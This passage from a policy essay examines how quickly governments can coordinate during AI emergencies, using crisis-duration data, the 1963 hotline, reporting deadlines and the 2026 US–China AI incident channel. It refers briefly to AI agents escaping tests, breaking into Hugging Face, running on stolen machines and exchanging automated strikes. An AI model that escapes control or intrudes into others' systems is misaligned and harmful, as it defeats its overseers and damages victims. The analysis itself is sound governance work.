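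Studies that cover only crises leave out disputes that never escalated. Iakhnis and James point out that this can distort conclusions about why escalation happens. It can also distort estimates of speed, since officials may have settled many dangerous incidents in an afternoon, before they became crises.

The near-crisis data fill only part of the gap, because the research team looked for candidates mainly in news archives and probably missed incidents that governments kept secret. In 2026, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, and the public found out only because people who knew about it talked to reporters.

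Chiba and Johnson also left out one-sided crises, in which one state thinks it is in a crisis and its opponent doesn't. Hewitt and Wilkenfeld (1999), in *One-Sided Crises in the International System*, found 109 of these between 1918 and 1994, about a quarter of the crises recorded for that period. An AI emergency could easily start this way. A government under attack from an escaped agent would see a crisis at once, while the government of the country the agent came from might know nothing about it.

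### Whether the figures apply to AI emergencies

Governments could have fewer than 70 days to deal with an AI emergency, because a crisis lasts until relations start to return to normal, which can be long after the decisive moment. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October, 12 days after Kennedy learned of them. That was only about a third of the way through the crisis, because the United States kept the quarantine in place until 20 November.

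In Turkey's dispute with Russia, the irreversible event came almost immediately, when Turkey shot down a Russian plane. The two governments took about seven months to begin repairing their relations.

The log-normal curve can show how much this matters. Suppose the decisive moment always came after the same fraction of a crisis:

| Decisive moment comes after | Crises that leave at least a day | Crises that leave at least a week |
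|---|---|---|
| a third of the total length | more than 99% | 84% |
| a tenth | 95% | 50% |
| a hundredth | 38% | 3% |

Real crises don't follow such a rule, and nobody has published the fractions for the whole dataset. Governments would usually have at least a week if most crises resemble Cuba, but often less than a day if many resemble the Turkish case. Researchers could narrow this down by dating the decisive move in each crisis from the event-level data.

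The data end in 2021, before AI agents could do much, and include no crisis that began with an AI system acting on its own. In past crises, people on both sides could also choose to wait, often without harm, but a self-copying program or an epidemic keeps growing while governments talk. Many AI emergencies would not count as crises under the project's definition, because an outbreak or a wave of criminal intrusions might not make leaders expect a military clash.

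The figures are still useful for estimating how long a confrontation between governments would last if an AI emergency caused one. Much of a crisis is bargaining, which faster software would probably shorten only a little. Half of the crises in Chiba and Johnson's sample lasted more than ten weeks, even though jet aircraft existed throughout the period and ballistic missiles could cross an ocean in half an hour for most of it. This comparison would fail if governments let machines decide when to strike, since people kept control of those earlier weapons.

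A fairly close precedent for discovering a rival's lead in AI came in September 1970, when American intelligence reported that the Soviet Union was building a submarine base at Cienfuegos in Cuba. The International Crisis Behavior Project codes this as a crisis triggered by an intelligence report and records no violence in it. The two governments settled it in about a month, mostly through private talks. American aircraft could photograph the harbour to check whether construction had stopped, but it would be much harder to check whether a rival had stopped training a model.

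## Which diplomatic processes fit which emergencies

Washington and Moscow had about a month to settle their dispute over Cienfuegos, which left time for several private talks. Many AI emergencies would leave less. If a government needs another government's help, it can succeed only if

time to tell the other side + time to agree + time to act < response window.

A duty officer can warn another country in minutes, while a treaty usually takes years. Most other diplomacy falls somewhere in between.

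### How long each tool takes

| Tool | Usual time | Dated example |
|---|---|---|
| Alert under standing rules | seconds to minutes | first Pacific-wide tsunami bulletin after Japan's earthquake of March 2011: about 10 minutes |
| Message or call between leaders | minutes to hours, if both want to talk | Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy, October 1962, before there was a hotline: nearly 12 hours |
| Formal notification | one to three days | Soviet announcement of the Chernobyl accident, April 1986: 68 hours |
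| Expert talks | weeks to months | joint mission of the World Health Organization (WHO) and China, early 2020: 19 days from agreement to start |
| Joint or matching statements | days before a summit, otherwise weeks | US–China promise of an AI incident channel, September 2026: five days from proposal to announcement |
| Binding agreement | months to years | convention on reporting nuclear accidents, 1986: five months from Chernobyl to adoption |

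Several of these examples were faster than normal. The 1986 convention followed a disaster that had frightened most of Europe, and the 2026 statements had a summit as their deadline. By comparison, governments started negotiating a pandemic agreement in December 2021 and adopted it in May 2025. Expert talks can also be slow to begin. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI, and the first meeting took place in Geneva six months later.

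The tsunami bulletin went out so quickly because the scientists on duty had standing authority to send it without consulting a minister. Governments are not known to share a comparable system for AI incidents.

### What the 1963 hotline changed

On 26 October 1962, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter that offered a way out of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The American embassy in Moscow had to translate it and send it as a coded telegram in several parts, so Washington did not have the full text for nearly 12 hours. The next morning, before Kennedy had replied, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter with tougher terms. When Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, he had the message read out on the radio to save time.

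The United States and the Soviet Union signed a hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line went into service 71 days later. It carried text because a written message is harder to misunderstand than a conversation through interpreters and gives the reader time to think. Operators tested the line every hour, so each side knew somebody was at the other end.

Leaders first used the hotline between Washington and Moscow in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to help. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

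A hotline shortens only the time a message spends in transit. Suppose each government needs an hour to draft a message, and an hour to translate and discuss the one it receives. A message and its reply then take four hours, even if transmission is instant. With a 12-hour delay each way, they take 28. The hotline lets the governments exchange views six times a day instead of less than once. That helps greatly in a crisis that lasts for days, but a ten-minute crisis would end before either government had drafted its first message.

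### Whether Beijing would answer

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but neither guarantees that the two sides will talk.

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the island of Hainan without permission. American diplomats called their Chinese counterparts for hours without getting an answer. China released the 24 crew members after 11 days.

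On 4 February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry said the American action had not created the right atmosphere. Austin did not hold talks with a Chinese defence minister until April 2024, more than 14 months later.

Part of the usual explanation is that Chinese officials can't say much until the leadership has settled on a position, which would slow an answer about an AI accident too. Chinese strategists have also long suspected that crisis lines encourage American forces to take risks near China by making those risks seem safer. That suspicion is less of an obstacle for AI accidents, which neither side wants and which could start in either country.

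Other evidence is more encouraging. China gave the United States some advance notice of its missile test over the Pacific in September 2024. Routine notices can also survive very bad relations. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would continue to announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

Unlike a call, a notice also works if nobody replies. If Washington sends Beijing a list of computers that a runaway agent is using, Chinese engineers can block them whether or not a minister answers the phone. I therefore think the failures of 2001 and 2023 are a stronger argument against relying on calls than against building a notification channel. But if a notice goes unanswered, the sender doesn't know whether anyone believed it.

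### Jiang's military hotline

Tianjiao Jiang has proposed a hotline for military AI incidents, such as an automated exchange of cyberattacks. As The Jerusalem Post describes it, either government could use the line to explain that its AI had acted by accident or without authorization, or to say that it was still investigating, before the other side concluded that the act was deliberate.

A close precedent is the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

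The most useful of Jiang's three messages may be that a government is still investigating, because it can send that message first. OpenAI took nine days to realize that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a government that waited for certainty would have said nothing during those nine days.

A government that ordered an attack could falsely call it an accident. The victim can partly check the claim if the government's message includes a promise the victim can verify. If the government says it will shut the system down by three o'clock, the victim can see whether the intrusion stops. Keeping the promise wouldn't prove the attack was an accident, but it would at least stop the damage.

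Neither the US nor China had publicly endorsed the military hotline by 21 September, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Days later, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The one-page Chinese statement gave few details, so it's unclear whether the memorandum will cover AI.

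### The US–China notification channel

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent kept the dispute over chip exports out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

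Kelly and colleagues wrote on 25 September that the summit that week had produced no formal AI agreement. But late that night the White House published a fact sheet that included the channel (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). China confirmed it the next day (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)).

Both governments therefore agreed only to set up the channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which each give the channel one sentence and don't define an incident. The American version refers to "SI incidents", because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", and the Chinese version refers to "AI incidents".

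The channel was still under development in November. In remarks released on 11 November, Bessent gave no start date and did not explain how the governments would handle alerts (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*). Six days later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the achievement Bessent reported afterwards was an agreement on human control of military AI.

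By 5 December, 71 days had passed since the White House announcement, as long as Washington and Moscow took to put the 1963 hotline into service after signing the agreement. Neither government has publicly said that the AI channel is working. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1963 agreement came with a technical annex, while the 2026 announcements left almost everything undecided.

The officials in charge may also be the wrong ones for some emergencies. China's commerce ministry said the September talks on AI took place within the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). These officials meet often, which helps, but a new tariff dispute could interrupt their contact. A Treasury official who receives an alert about a military system would also have to find somebody who can stop it.

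On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed a secure channel to Beijing modelled on the one to Moscow. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) reports that it would cover a major malfunction, loss of control over an autonomous system, or another serious incident that threatens either country's security. This is more specific than anything the two governments have published, though "serious" still needs a definition. Cantwell's framework, which isn't law, also calls for reporting serious failures and sharing information about serious incidents with allies.

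The reporting of failures may matter more than the line to Beijing, because a government can't pass on what its companies haven't told it.

### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Existing rules differ in how long they allow, when the clock starts and who receives the report:

| Rule | Clock starts | Deadline | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | the accident | "forthwith" | states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency |
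| WHO's International Health Regulations (2005) | the government has assessed the event | 24 hours | WHO |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | the company becomes aware | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 (in force since 2026) | the company discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's emergency office, or for imminent danger a suitable authority such as the police |

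Countries created the nuclear convention because the Soviet Union was slow to disclose the Chernobyl accident. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union did not announce it until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. The convention requires countries to give notice "forthwith" of accidents that could release dangerous radiation into another country, but they could disagree about how many hours that allows.

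Under the health regulations, a government has 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 to notify the WHO. If the WHO asks about a rumour, the government must reply within 24 hours. On 1 January 2020 the WHO asked China about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and China provided information on 3 January. The 24-hour limit probably encouraged a quick answer, but the WHO had no way to enforce the deadline.

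The EU code, which companies sign voluntarily, sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people's health, rights or property. If the incident continues, the company must send an update at least every four weeks.

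SB 53 covers fewer cases. Unless another part of the definition applies, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if somebody dies or is injured. If a foreign state stole a leading model, the developer might have no duty under this part of the law to report the theft until someone was hurt, and by then nobody could recover the weights.

Neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires anyone to warn China or any other national government outside the EU. The delay before such a government learns of an incident is the sum of several steps:

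total delay = discovery + company's report + government's assessment + notification.

Suppose the agents that broke into Hugging Face on 11 July had broken into a Chinese company instead. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July. If OpenAI had then taken the full five days that the EU code allows, and the American government had taken the WHO's full limits of 48 and 24 hours, Beijing would have received notice on 28 July, 17 days after the break-in. Discovering the agents on the first day would have shortened that delay by nine days, while an instant hotline might have shortened it by one.

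OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, well before any of these limits would have expired. Companies can disclose incidents much faster than the rules require, especially when the victim has already gone public. But the Australian authorities waited at least two months to hear about the intrusion into their Medicare website.

### When to tell another country

RAND has found that no clear threshold triggers an emergency response to an AI incident. This is a problem at home, and it also weakens any promise to notify other countries, because a government can hardly promise to report an emergency when it can't say when one begins. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China also lack a common understanding of how to respond. One of them might therefore mistake a technical event for an attack.

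In April 2026 Gomez and colleagues proposed criteria for referring an AI incident to other states. The health regulations show how such criteria can work. They ask four questions about an outbreak:

- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

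Under the International Health Regulations, a government has to notify the WHO of an event if it answers yes to any two of four questions about it. The government doesn't need to know the cause, which is very useful in the first hours.

An AI version could keep the first three questions, broadening harm to health to harm of any kind, and replace the fourth with "Could another state mistake this for an attack?" The July break-in was serious and unusual, so it would have qualified as soon as Hugging Face recognized it. The November intrusion at Barracuda probably would not have qualified, because attacks with AI tools were common by then and this one did limited damage. The wave of attacks that autumn would have qualified as a whole, because it was serious and affected many countries. The rule would therefore need to cover groups of small incidents, which would require someone to keep count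 of them.

No such rule would have covered the false report about a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, because nobody knew at first that it was an AI incident. American aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials found that AI had written at least part of the report, according to TechSpot. An ordinary diplomatic call to Beijing about the cargo might still have helped, but the officials making it would have had to decide whether to believe the answer.

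Strict criteria miss real emergencies, while loose ones produce false alarms. In the simplest model, a government should send a notice when

p × B > C,

where p is the probability that the incident is real and serious, B is what an early warning would save, and C is what the notice costs. If an early warning saves a hundred times as much as a notice costs, the government should send one even when it is only slightly more than 1% sure. Every false alarm makes the next notice less credible, though, and so reduces B.

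Reporting an emergency honestly can seriously harm the country that does it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain and others had restricted flights from the region. A government that reports a runaway AI agent reveals what its companies can build and how badly they guarded it, and it may face sanctions or demands for compensation.

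Governments could make reporting less risky by agreeing not to punish prompt reports, or by starting with information that reveals little. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests limited exchanges of technical information without sensitive details, but warns that distrust could hold back even these. Governments could share a list of hostile internet addresses, for example, which would help the victim and reveal almost nothing about the model.

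### Commitments drafted in advance

The "off-the-shelf" agreements that Chatham House proposed in March 2026 would save time once both governments know about an incident. During a crisis, lawyers would need days to settle what "pause" means, which systems it covers and how long it lasts. If they have done this beforehand, the leaders only have to decide whether to use the text and fill in the blanks.

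Suppose two governments need six days to negotiate a temporary halt to certain uses of a model, and four of those days go on wording. If the text were already written, they would need only two days, which would let them finish in time in a five-day emergency. It would make little difference in a two-month emergency, where they would have had time anyway, or in a ten-minute one, where even two days is too long.

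A government might prepare texts that are useful in many kinds of emergency, such as a request to preserve computer records, a promise not to exploit the other side's outage, or a joint appeal to companies that rent out computing power. A detailed text written for one scenario will probably be wrong in some important way if something else happens, and officials could lose time adapting it.

An unsigned draft is easier to obtain in advance than a signed text because it leaves both governments free to refuse, but someone with authority still has to approve it during the crisis. Chatham House's approach of preparing a draft is therefore best suited to emergencies that unfold over several days, and faster ones need a commitment that is already in force.

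### Matching the tools to the events

The windows in the table are rough ranges based on the timings for each kind of event, assuming somebody detects the problem reasonably early.

| Event | Response window | Slowest tool that still fits | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated exchange between two countries' systems | seconds to minutes | none, except an agreement already in force | keep systems from striking abroad on their own |
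| Suspected attack on nuclear command | under 10 to 30 minutes | message between leaders on an open line, at the long end | say that the event was an accident or is under investigation |
| Single AI-assisted intrusion | under an hour to two days | formal notification, at the long end | get servers in another country disconnected |
| Wave of intrusions | weeks to months | joint statement after expert talks | share warnings and act against tools and suppliers |
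| Agents that escape from a test | days to weeks | formal notification | tell victims whose agents they are and which passwords to cancel |
| Secret theft of weights, once discovered | weeks to months | expert talks, possibly a short bilateral agreement | keep the copy secure and limit its use |
| Public leak of weights | a day or two | formal notification | warn others to prepare, since recall will fail |
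| Rogue agents on stolen machines | hours to a day | alert under standing rules | have owners disconnect machines |
| Rogue agents on rented chips | months to years | binding agreement | make rental companies check their customers everywhere |
| Anthrax or another non-contagious attack | days | formal notification | find and treat people who were exposed and have travelled |
| Contagious disease | 10 to 40 days | expert talks | share samples and coordinate restrictions |
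| Capability jump, before a rival reacts | weeks to months | joint statement after expert talks | reassure the rival and agree on inspections |

An emergency detected late needs a faster diplomatic process. If a contagious disease has an R of 5 and health services notice it at 100,000 infections, six days remain before there are a million. The 2020 mission to China took 19 days to begin, so a similar mission would arrive too late, and governments would have to manage with notifications and whatever their laboratories sent each other.

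An emergency involving rogue agents on rented chips would leave time even for a treaty. An international rule would be more valuable here than for almost any other emergency in the table, because a rental company that checks its customers achieves little if the agents can move to a country where nobody does. The long window also makes it tempting to wait. In the example where the number of agents doubles every 3.3 months, there would be about 150 times as many agents at the end of a two-year treaty negotiation as at the start.

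A treaty on a stolen model would need the thief to take part, even if there seems to be time to negotiate one. The victim would be asking a government that probably denies the theft to make promises about a model it says it doesn't have. The two sides might agree on a general pledge to guard all powerful models, which the thief could accept without admitting anything.

A capability jump leaves plenty of time only while nobody feels threatened. If the rival issues an ultimatum, its deadline sets the time available, and the leaders have to rely on messages and calls again.

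The table also assumes that the governments want the same outcome. If one of them ordered the attack, as in many state-backed intrusions, a faster channel won't make that government help. Deterrence and sanctions may still influence its next decision, but they take months to work.

### What diplomacy can do in a crisis of minutes

Suppose two countries' automated defences start attacking each other, and the two governments have excellent hotlines. A duty officer notices within a minute and reaches the other capital two minutes later. Explaining the problem through an interpreter takes three minutes, deciding whether to believe it takes ten, and passing the order to the right unit takes four. The total is 20 minutes, which is optimistic. An exchange of ten automated moves that lasted 20 seconds would have ended before the duty officer noticed it.

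A faster telephone can't solve this, because people still need time to understand the message and decide. Agreements help only if they have already changed how the systems behave. They take weeks or years to negotiate, but then work at machine speed. If both governments have removed their systems' authority to act in foreign networks without approval, the exchange can't start. If they have agreed on a compulsory wait before each response, the exchange starts slowly enough for a call to matter. An agreed list of forbidden targets, such as nuclear command networks, would not prevent the exchange but would keep it away from the most dangerous places.

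Even an automatic alert between the systems themselves would work only if the governments had agreed beforehand on what it means and that their systems must obey it. With such an agreement, one country's system could signal that its action was an error, and the other's could stop. The governments would also have to make the signal hard to fake, or an attacker could send it to switch off its target's defences.

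The agreement that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen is a first step towards such a rule. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says in one sentence both that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". An automatic strike on a server that seems to be the source of an intrusion is a military decision, but few commanders would call it a major action. If the agreement covers only major actions, it would allow the exchange that Jiang fears.

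*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. It would also be very hard to check, since an outsider can't see whether software waits for a person. Governments that distrust each other may suspect cheating and keep their own systems automatic.

That objection is serious, though it doesn't make the agreement worthless. Both countries would benefit from avoiding an accidental war, so each has some reason to comply even when nobody is watching. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous manoeuvres when their ships and aircraft were near each other. The agreement had no inspectors, but the two navies met every year to review incidents, and most accounts credit it with making them rarer. Two governments could review automated cyber responses in the same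 way, if they were willing to discuss them.

Hotlines would still be useful after the first few minutes. Once the machines had stopped, both governments would have to decide whether to retaliate, and past crises suggest that this could take weeks. A message that the strike was unauthorized would come too late to prevent the damage, but it could still influence how the leaders responded. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they could settle which military actions count as "major" and when the channel will open.
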